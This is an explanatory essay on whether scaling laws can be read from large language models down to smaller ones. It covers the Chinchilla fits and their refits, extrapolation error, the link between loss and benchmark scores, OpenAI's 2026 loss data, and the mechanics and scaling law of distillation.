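# Should scaling laws be read from large AI models down to small ones?

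## What does it mean to read a scaling law upward or downward?

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs to predict a language model's error from its size, the amount of text it learned from, or the computation used to train it. Developers mostly read scaling laws upward. Before paying to train a large model, they train a batch of small ones, fit the formula to the results, and estimate how well a far larger model should do. A forecaster who reads a scaling law downward takes what a large model can do today as evidence of what much smaller models will do later, often because the small ones will learn from the large one.

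Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes two of the company's models that differ in size, which is measured by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and Inkling-Small, which began training later, has 276 billion. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, Inkling-Small scored 31.6% and Inkling scored 29.7%.

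For part of its training, Inkling-Small learned from Inkling through distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities. The company used a variant called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token (a word or piece of a word). The company also changed the mix of training text and the training recipe, then gave the student two more weeks of trial-and-error practice on coding tasks, so we can't tell from the scores how much the teacher contributed. Inkling still leads on knowledge and factual accuracy, and it scored 23.7% on a banking test for AI agents, against 15.5% for Inkling-Small.

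The gap in size can be much wider. Alibaba Cloud reported in April 2026 that its Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The company's earlier Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 397 billion, scored 76.2. The earlier model has about 15 times as many parameters in total, but it is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, in this case 17 billion. Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion, so it is the smaller model in terms of memory but the larger one in terms of computation per token.

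### The standard formula

The usual scaling law gives loss, which is a model's average error when it predicts the next token of a text (lower is better). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote it like this:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, however good the training. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. Adding parameters reduces only the $A/N^{\alpha}$ term, and adding text reduces only the $B/D^{\beta}$ term. Researchers estimate $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from their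 training runs.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. This total is called training compute and is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren Millidge (2026) compares this choice to using a telescope, with model size as the aperture and training data as the exposure time. An astronomer can resolve a faint object with a wide aperture and a short exposure or with a narrow aperture and a long one.

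Hoffmann and colleagues provide a clear example of reading a scaling law upward. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and used the results to estimate the best use of the compute that went into Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, the biggest training budget was $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, while Gopher's was $5.76 \times 10^{23}$, nearly 200 times as much. They concluded that the model should have been about four times smaller and trained on about four times more text, though the method that used a fitted formula put the best size at 40 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and also beat a model with 530 billion parameters.

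In one of the best-known successes of the upward reading, Chinchilla beat much larger models without learning from a teacher, because the larger models had been trained on too little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Gopher and the earlier GPT-3 were trained on one or two tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 that became the rule of thumb after Chinchilla. That rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users may therefore overtrain a small model, using far more text than the rule recommends, because the result is cheap to run.

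*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between those runs and the larger ones grew.

Going down the same curve, if $N$ falls and everything else stays the same, the loss rises. Training on more text can make up for some of this, but the formula gives no reason to expect models of a given size to improve from one year to the next. The downward reading is a forecast that the formula's constants will change because developers will have better text, training methods or teacher models. It is usually also a forecast about benchmark scores, which are not in the formula. Millidge points out that clear scaling laws exist only for the relation between the number of parameters, the amount of text from one fixed source, and loss on that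 same kind of text, and that people often apply them well beyond this.

### Three claims inside the downward reading

The claim that large models show where small ones are going could be a claim about order, prediction or evidence. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and different facts are relevant to each.

The order claim is that abilities appear in large models first and in small ones later. The weak form is only about dates, and it already has an exception. Chinchilla's 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, was the best result at the time, ahead of much larger models. The strong form is that the large model has to exist before anybody can build the small one. Release dates are weak evidence for this, since developers might build the large model first only because it is the quickest way to a new result. Better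 evidence would be an ability that developers repeatedly failed to get into a small model until they used a larger one to help. A small model that gained the ability from human-written text alone would count against the strong form.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that a developer who wants a single small model and has no teacher model yet should generally train the small model directly. Training a large model only to distill it into one small model usually isn't worth the compute, even if it would work. Distillation can be the better choice when the teacher already exists.

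The prediction claim is that a forecaster can use a large model's abilities to predict what later small models will do. It could be true even if no small model ever learned from a large one, for instance because better training text improves both. A useful forecast has to name an ability, a size and a date. The claim is stronger the less the delay between large and small models varies across abilities, and the more often forecasts recorded in advance come true. It is weaker if small models never gain some abilities. The Inkling pair gives mixed evidence, since the small model soon passed the large one on reasoning and coding but not on factual knowledge.

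Researchers disagree about why small models improve, which matters for this claim. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argues that distillation is the main reason a given quality of answer gets cheaper to produce each year. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that learn from them, and the small ones can then do things that used to require a bigger model. (Byrnes wrote the piece quickly and disclaims expertise.) Millidge puts more weight on the choice of training text. In Millidge's view, tiny models now beat the very large models of a few years ago largely because developers train them on text much closer to the skills people care about and, Millidge adds cynically, to the tests.

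The two explanations overlap, because large models write some of that better text, but they lead to different forecasts. If Byrnes is right, progress in small models should slow soon after the largest models stop improving, since a technique like distillation gives a one-time gain unless the teacher keeps getting better. If Millidge is right, small models could go on improving for as long as developers find better text, mostly at the skills developers choose that text to teach. A list of those skills would then be a better guide to next year's small models than the full range of what a large model can do today.

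The evidence claim concerns what we can conclude from a strong small model. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters and scored 31.6% on that exam, which a sceptic might take to show that size matters less than people thought. A defender of scale might reply that the example doesn't count, because a model more than three times larger taught it. Whether that reply works depends on what scale was supposed to be needed for. Inkling-Small refutes the thesis that a model needs 975 billion parameters to *hold* the ability, whoever the teacher was, but not the thesis that somebody needs a very large model to *get* the ability in the first place.

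An experiment could settle the second thesis for a given case by training the same student twice, with the same text and the same compute, once with the teacher and once without. If the untaught student does much worse, the defender has a point; if it does about as well, the teacher made little difference. A fair count of a taught model's compute also includes some share of the compute used for the teacher. Chinchilla is informative because it had no teacher, so its compute is simple to count. It used about the same compute as Gopher, a model four times its size, and beat it. That is evidence against parameters as the measure of scale, but not against compute.

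The defender's reply can become impossible to refute. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that any small model is "almost certainly distilled". That may well be true, but someone who assumes it of every small model has decided in advance that none of them can count as evidence against scale. Benchmark scores alone can't settle the dispute. VentureBeat reported that Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 80.1 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has more than ten times as many parameters. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, also puts the small model ahead on MMLU-Pro, by 82.5 to 80.8. Without a record of how Qwen3.5-9B was trained, neither result supports the sceptic or the defender on how a model acquires such an ability.

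### Karpathy's conjecture

Karpathy had given a mechanism for the strong order claim in July 2024, when he wrote that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller". The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again* (2024) sets out his reasoning. He argued that current models are so large because training makes them memorise the internet. Online text mixes demonstrations of thinking with facts, so a model cannot easily learn the thinking without storing the facts. A large model that has absorbed both can help rewrite the text into a cleaner synthetic form. The next model trains on the rewritten text and produces better text for its successor, and this repeats until the result is a "perfect training set". Karpathy thought that even a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would then seem smart, though it might do worse on tests like MMLU that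 reward remembered facts.

In the 2025 interview, Karpathy said that perhaps 20 years from now, a "cognitive core" of about a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation and look up the facts it lacked. Patel asked why it shouldn't be far smaller, given that gpt-oss-20b was already better than the original GPT-4, which had more than a trillion parameters. Karpathy answered, mostly from intuition, that a model should need at least a billion "knobs" to do something interesting, and that it has to carry some knowledge to think without constantly looking things up.

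This was a conjecture in 2024, and it rests on several assumptions, each of which could be wrong independently of the others. One is that thinking can be separated from factual knowledge. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts this because people learn to reason from concrete cases, and a model trained without those cases might not learn to reason either. Another is that the rewriting requires a larger model, rather than human editors or a model of the same size. Finally, a small model might be unable to absorb even a perfect training set.

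Model sizes went up and then down, which fits the conjecture but does little to confirm it. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and its successor GPT-4o at around 200 billion, a guess from price and speed that could be off by a factor of two. Erdil thought distillation and synthetic text had contributed to the decline, but also listed causes unrelated to large models rewriting the internet. Demand had exploded, which made it worthwhile to overtrain small models. The Chinchilla result had corrected an old mistake about size, and developers wanted models that could produce long chains of reasoning cheaply. Erdil expected the next generation to grow again, to GPT-4's size or a little beyond.

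### Frontier progress and catch-up

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Frontier progress means reaching a level of ability that no model had before. Catch-up means matching an earlier model's ability with less compute or fewer parameters.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) explains why people treat reading upward and reading downward as one process. On a graph of capability against training compute, a better method or better training text moves the line to the left. A developer can then reach the old level with less compute, or use the same compute as before and reach a higher level. For example, gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU. If the new line is parallel to the old one, a single number describes both the compute saved and the gain in effective compute for the largest models.

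The scaling curves of two designs often aren't parallel. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 6.3 at $10^{15}$ FLOP to 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$, so a saving measured on small runs would badly understate the gain on larger ones.

Distillation can make the two diverge in the opposite direction. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Once the teacher exists, that is a thirtyfold saving in compute, but it did not raise the best available ability. A forecaster who expected frontier models to improve at the same rate would badly overestimate their progress.

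The upward reading is relevant to the frontier because it estimates the loss of the next, larger run, but it doesn't predict when the same result will fit on a laptop. The downward reading concerns how existing abilities will spread, which might matter even if the frontier stood still. Epoch AI gives the example of a frontier model that can help a novice develop a biological weapon. Once such a model exists, the speed at which smaller models catch up determines how long it takes before novices can afford to train one themselves.

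## How far can a fitted scaling law be trusted in each direction?

A forecaster can use the Chinchilla formula to work out how much text a small model would need to match a larger model's loss. With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, the formula is

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. Adding the constant gives a loss of about 1.94.

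A model with 7 billion parameters has a larger size term, 0.183, so its data term must fall to 0.064 to match Chinchilla's loss. That takes about 40 trillion tokens, or roughly 5,700 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. By the $6ND$ rule, training the smaller model would take about 2.8 times as much compute as training Chinchilla, but generating each token would take only about a tenth as much as it does with Chinchilla.

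Overtraining of this kind eventually stops working, because extra text reduces only the data term. A model with $N$ parameters can never get below $E + A/N^{\alpha}$. If the large model has $N_0$ parameters and trained on $D_0$ tokens, the smallest model that could match it has

$$N_{\min} = \left(\frac{A}{A/N_0^{\alpha} + B/D_0^{\beta}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

parameters. For Chinchilla, this size floor is about 2.9 billion. The constant $E$ drops out because it is the same for both models.

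### How much the floor depends on the fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They took their data from a figure in the original paper, converting each dot's position and colour into a training run's model size, compute budget and loss. Using 240 of these runs, they estimated $E$ at about 1.817, $A$ at 482, $B$ at 2,085, $\alpha$ at 0.348 and $\beta$ at 0.366.

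With these values, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, and a 7-billion-parameter model would level off at about 2.00 even with unlimited text. The minimum size needed to match Chinchilla rises to 10.7 billion parameters. Both fits use the same experiments, but under the first, a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size can match it with less than three times the compute, while under the second it can't match it at all.

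Part of the difference arises because the original fitting program stopped too early. It averaged the errors over the runs when it should have summed them. Besiroglu and colleagues found this mistake, and one of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed it. The original paper also reported error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Rounding also changes the predictions surprisingly much. The Chinchilla team rounded the exponent $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28. With the unrounded values from the same faulty fit, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 106 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss instead of 40 trillion, which takes 7.6 times Chinchilla's compute. The smallest model that could match that loss with unlimited data has 3.9 billion parameters.

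The table shows how much training text smaller models would need to match Chinchilla's loss under each fit, and their training compute as a multiple of Chinchilla's.

| Smaller model | Original fit, rounded | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 2.4 trillion tokens (0.84×) | 3.6 trillion tokens (1.3×) |
| 20 billion parameters | 4.3 trillion tokens (0.89×) | 16 trillion tokens (3.3×) |
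| 7 billion parameters | 40 trillion tokens (2.8×) | cannot match it |
| Size floor | 2.9 billion parameters | 10.7 billion parameters |

The two fits differ moderately at half of Chinchilla's size and contradict each other at a tenth, because they divide up the loss that Chinchilla could in principle have avoided differently. In the original fit, about two thirds of that loss comes from limited text, and a smaller model can make up for its size by training on more text to reduce that part. In the re-estimate, a little under half of the loss comes from limited text, so a smaller model has less to gain from more text.

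The re-estimate deserves more trust. It fits the recovered points better, and it implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Chinchilla's training and with two of the original paper's three methods. The original fit implies about 70, which is why the table shows smaller models matching Chinchilla with less compute. But "never" is still a strong conclusion to draw from the re-estimate. The 7-billion model misses Chinchilla's loss by only 0.025, and Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss from the figure only to within about 0.01. The standard error on $B$ is also more than half of $B$.

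The advice on how to split a training budget between model size and training data has held up much better than the fitted loss floor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed the advice. Hoffmann and colleagues had also repeated one of their methods on web text and on computer code, and both times found that model size and training data should grow at close to equal rates.

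I think the contrast comes down to where the runs were.

For each compute budget, the Chinchilla team trained models smaller and larger than the best size, so they could see the loss fall and then rise again as size increased. Their longest runs used about 500 billion tokens, so applying the fitted law to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 trillion tokens means extrapolating to roughly 80 times as much text. The law's loss floor for a model of a given size extrapolates further still, because it assumes infinite text.

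The formula also assumes that the model doesn't train on the same text twice. Hoffmann and colleagues limited their conclusions to training that goes through a dataset no more than once, though even Chinchilla went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. With the same mix of sources, a run of 40 trillion tokens would go through the main web collection about 35 times and Wikipedia nearly 100 times.

The formula also assumes that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one, because it adds a size term to a data term. *Skaling* (2026) compares this additive formula with one in which size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, the interacting formula had about a third of the additive formula's error when predicting larger models and less than half when predicting longer training. The two did about equally badly on the most distant runs. A floor calculated from an additive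 formula could therefore be wrong even if every coefficient were estimated perfectly.

The floor also depends on which large model the forecaster chooses as the target, because overtrained large models are harder for small ones to match. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, could have improved a lot with more text. If it had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, the floor for matching it would be about 9 billion parameters on the original fit and 27 billion on the re-estimate.

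These floors hold only for a fixed training recipe and fixed data. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future training methods should aim to raise the exponents, and raising them would move the floors. Learning from a teacher model follows its own scaling law, and the number of facts a small model can store is a separate limit. So the 2.9 billion and 10.7 billion figures are estimates of what more text alone could have done for models built like Chinchilla, and they are poor evidence about what a 7-billion-parameter model can reach with later methods.

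### Extrapolating from small runs

Upward extrapolation has also gone wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law based mostly on models much smaller than Chinchilla's test runs. Many of their models had under 100 million parameters. They advised a developer with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. According to the Chinchilla results, both should grow to a little more than three times their original size.

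*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving embedding parameters out of its counts and running its experiments at small scale. Embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers a model works with, make up a large share of a tiny model but a negligible share of a huge one, so leaving them out bends the curve at the small end. Simulating the Chinchilla study under Kaplan's conditions gives an exponent close to Kaplan's.

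The Chinchilla runs also showed some curvature. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best results, the lines gave different predictions for large compute budgets. The researchers did not correct for this, but noted that even smaller models than they recommended might be best at large scale. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in formula, training set-up and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check their findings.

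Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how small the runs can get before a scaling law disappears. They fitted the law on models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models with 67 to 134 million, and tested it on models with 268 million. The law held across that range, up to about eight times the size of the largest model used in the fit.

Lourie and colleagues' scaling law held only after they had tuned the hyperparameters extensively. These are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, they could see a law, but it predicted larger models poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

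Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings. About 8% of the combinations the team tried on the 4-million-parameter models came within a small margin of the best loss, compared with 28% on the 134-million-parameter models. A researcher who tunes every size lightly will make the smallest models look worse than they are, which changes the slope of the fitted curve. Earlier failures to find scaling laws in tiny models may have been due more to poor tuning than to the models' size.

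Even with careful tuning, a fitted scaling law becomes less reliable far from the model sizes used to fit it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near those sizes and spread apart at larger sizes.

This is because the formula's size and data terms both shrink as models and datasets grow, so the prediction becomes mostly an estimate of $E$. On Hoffmann's coefficients, the size term adds about 1.1 to the loss of a 34-million-parameter model but only 0.08 to the loss of a 70-billion-parameter one. $E$ is hard to estimate from small runs because their losses are still far above it. A slightly higher $E$ with a slightly steeper curve can fit the same small runs almost as well, and the two fits diverge only at sizes nobody has tested.

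This can change which design a team chooses. The same researchers compared two versions of a transformer, one with normalization (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) before each main operation and one with it after. Normalizing first worked better at every size where the laws were reliable. But when the researchers fitted a separate $E$ for each design, the other design appeared to win at some larger size. When they fitted one shared $E$, that reversal disappeared. They advise comparing designs at sizes close to those measured, and being wary of choosing a design because it has the lowest predicted loss at sizes far from them.

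Small runs remain attractive because they use so little compute. If training text grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Doing many small runs makes the fit much more precise at small sizes, but it can't replace a few runs closer to the target size.

### From loss to abilities

Most forecasts are about what a model will be able to do, so they must also predict task performance from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend.

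The trends also depended on seemingly minor choices. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure loss on a common text, and switching that text from web pages to computer code could reverse which training set looked better for a given task. Two studies with ten tasks and several training sets in common got differently shaped curves for three of those tasks. On BoolQ, a question-answering test, one study saw no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

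The 39% comes from one collection of models and tasks, and according to the paper, better methods might make such forecasts more reliable. But more recently, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They tested the usual approach, which predicts accuracy from loss using an S-shaped curve, on 66 tasks. They gave it the true future loss, so any error had to come from converting loss to accuracy. Its predictions were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average.

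That error is large relative to how little some scores varied. On MMLU, the curve was off by 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for always guessing the average score from the training data. Errors were about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar ones. A small neural network given the loss on individual tokens and the first fifth of each model's scores cut the average error to 1.99 points, so averaging the loss seems to discard useful information.

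Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training text stays fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes, citing earlier work, that models trained on the same text and with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. This pattern doesn't hold when the text changes, which is a problem for anyone reading a scaling law downward, since better text is one of the main reasons small models improve.

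A small model's loss could stay above a large model's forever, and the small model could still match it on benchmarks. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose over time, about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to closed models. If it roughly does, a limit on how low a small model's loss can go is a weak argument that small models will never have a given ability.

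### Innovations that help more at large scale

A scaling law fitted on small runs can also mislead about which research ideas matter. Suppose that under an old method the avoidable part of the loss falls with training compute $C$ as $C^{-a}$, and under a new one as $C^{-b}$, with $b$ larger than $a$. The compute saved by switching then grows as

$$\text{saving} \propto C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale, so a small experiment measures it correctly. If $a/b$ is 0.8, every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 2.5. In that case, a researcher who measured only small runs would see a modest improvement and might drop the idea.

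The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM fits this pattern. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put this advantage at a factor of 7.9 for an easy loss target and 29 for a harder one. Most of the other changes they tested had small benefits that stayed about the same with scale. A modern transformer and one without several improvements made since 2017 had almost identical scaling exponents.

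An earlier estimate held that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A later attempt to explain that gain accounted for less than a factor of 100 at small scale. Extrapolating the results to the compute of 2023 gave a factor of 3,360, and 88% of that (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

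The models in these experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, so the argument that small runs understate large gains itself depends on a long extrapolation from small runs. The growing advantage of transformers within the tested range is solid evidence, but the 3,360 and 88% figures are much less certain.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparent steady yearly progress in methods came from steadily growing budgets, which let developers benefit more from the same few ideas. Progress at small budgets would have been much slower than usually estimated. A forecaster shouldn't apply an efficiency gain measured on the largest models unchanged to a hobbyist's training run.

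A model with few parameters can still be trained with a lot of compute, though. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, slightly more than Gopher used. So an overtrained small model may gain a lot from innovations that work best with more compute, unless their benefit depends on having many parameters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that past innovations favoured large scale because compute was growing, so researchers looked for methods that worked well with more of it. If so, more effort aimed at small models could produce methods that suit them better.

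### The loss record of 2026

OpenAI has since published rare data on how loss changes as a leading developer keeps revising its methods. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5 and argues for using such losses to compare developers and set shared safety standards. OpenAI measured loss, also called log-perplexity, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it kept out of training.

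Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

A standard scaling law predicts the opposite. With the Chinchilla exponents and compute split optimally between model size and training text, the avoidable part of the loss falls roughly as $C^{-0.15}$, or $C^{-0.18}$ with the re-estimated exponents. If compute grows about fourfold a year, that part shrinks by around a fifth each year. Each year's drop is smaller than the last, so the curve should gradually flatten.

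METR's graph doesn't show that a scaling law failed, because it plots loss against release date, while a scaling law predicts loss from model size and the amount of training text. If a developer waited two years and then trained a far larger model, the graph would show a sudden drop in loss even if the law were exactly right.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, the main stage of learning from text. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

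OpenAI's own numbers fit a stall in the loss fairly well. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses from the post of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop is about as large as the entire fall in METR's fitted line up to February 2026, which suggests that later models barely improved on GPT-4's loss until then. Some of them were probably smaller than GPT-4, which would also have kept the loss from falling.

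On gw's account, a scaling law fitted to OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 could have correctly estimated the result of spending more on the same recipe and still failed to predict the acceleration, because it had no term for research that would change the recipe or for when the company would spend the money. Forecasts for small models have the same gap, since they too depend mostly on changes to the recipe.

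The fall in loss hasn't produced even gains in ability either. OpenAI's post links a loss of about 0.76 to the start of its groundbreaking results in mathematics. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability, the Epoch index and another called MCI, show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as those used to work through a problem. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presents Anthropic's own loss curve and considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. That loss doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

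## When does learning from a larger model beat learning from data alone?

A scaling law fitted to ordinary training runs doesn't account for many possible changes to the training method, such as adding a teacher model. The student still trains on the same kind of text, but it learns to predict a different target.

### What the teacher's probabilities add

Suppose a training text contains the words "She poured the coffee into the" and the next word is "mug". A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to "mug". In distillation, a teacher reads the same words and the student tries to match all of the teacher's probabilities. With just three candidate words, the numbers might look like this:

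| Next word | Student's probability | Target in ordinary training | Target in distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| mug | 0.20 | 1 | 0.35 |
| shoe | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |

Each training step pushes the student's score for a word up or down in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. In ordinary training, that difference is +0.80 for "mug", -0.50 for "cup" and -0.30 for "shoe", so the step pushes "cup" down harder than "shoe", even though people pour coffee into cups. With the teacher's target, the difference is +0.15 for "mug" and +0.10 for "cup", so the step pushes both up and only "shoe" down.

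The distillation loss for one token is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -\sum_{a} p_T(a)\,\log p_S(a)$$

where $p_T(a)$ and $p_S(a)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to word $a$. In the example it comes to 1.04. A student that matched the teacher exactly would bring it down to 0.82. The difference of 0.22 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

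Given enough text, ordinary training would teach the student nearly the same probabilities. If "cup" follows those words 60 times in 100, the student learns to give it a probability of about 60%. But after 100 such sentences, the share of "mug" would still typically be off by about five percentage points, and most long stretches of text occur only once. The teacher can estimate the probabilities for the student from a single sentence. Its estimate may be wrong, though, and showing the student more of the teacher's answers won't correct it. Busbridge and colleagues list several other explanations of why distillation works and note that researchers haven't agreed on one.

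Much of the extra information is in the probabilities the teacher gives to less likely words. When Busbridge and colleagues trained students only on the teacher's top choice (always "cup", in the example), the students became overconfident, and longer training made this worse. Students that learned from the full set of probabilities stayed well calibrated, meaning that words they gave a 60% chance were right about 60% of the time.

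In 2006, Bucila and colleagues showed that one small model could learn to imitate an ensemble, a group of models that predict together. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the method under the name "distillation" in 2015. The training text usually comes from an ordinary dataset, but in on-policy distillation the student, the model being trained, writes it. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) avoids on-policy distillation partly because each training step would take much more compute.

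The benefit of learning from a larger model can be small. In a comparison from *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024), a model trained with a teacher averaged 38.3 on eight tests, compared with 37.7 for the same model trained without one. The largest gain was in grade-school mathematics, and three of the eight scores were slightly lower with the teacher.

### The distillation scaling law

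Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, wanted to predict how good a student model will be before training it. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Teachers and students trained on separate parts of the dataset, and the students learned only to match the teacher's probabilities.

The team arranged the runs in three ways. They gave each of six teachers many students of different sizes, within fixed compute budgets for the student. They also held the student fixed and varied the teacher's size and training text within fixed budgets for the teacher. Finally, they paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and varied how long the students trained. To 697 runs they fitted this formula:

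$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c_0}\,M\,G$$

The factors $M$ and $G$ are

$$M = \left(1+(r/d_1)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad G = \left(A'N_S^{-\alpha'}+B'D_S^{-\beta'}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ is the student's final loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, both measured on real text. The student has $N_S$ parameters and learns from $D_S$ tokens. $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The team estimated it with a separate scaling law fitted to 73 runs. The ratio $r$ is $L_T/\widetilde{L}_S$, and the other nine symbols are fitted constants.

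The student's loss is the teacher's loss, $L_T$, plus a shortfall. The shortfall includes a factor $G$, which resembles the Chinchilla formula and shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text. It also includes a factor $L_T^{-c_0}$, with $c_0$ at about 2.5, which grows as the teacher improves because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

The factor $M$ compares teacher and student. If the teacher is weak relative to the student, $M$ is close to zero, so the student copies the teacher almost perfectly and ends up about as bad. If the teacher is much stronger, $M$ is close to one and the full shortfall applies to the student. The constant $d_1$, about 1.3, sets where the change happens, while $c_1$ and $f_1$ set how sharp it is.

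The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, including for students stronger than the ones used to fit it. That error is small for a loss prediction, but many of the differences in loss between distillation and ordinary training are about the same size.

The teacher's size and training text don't appear in the formula. Plotting student loss against teacher size gave the researchers a separate curve for each teacher budget, but plotting it against teacher loss merged the curves into one. This makes sense because the student receives only the teacher's probabilities, not its parameters or training text. A small teacher trained for a long time can therefore replace a larger one with the same loss.

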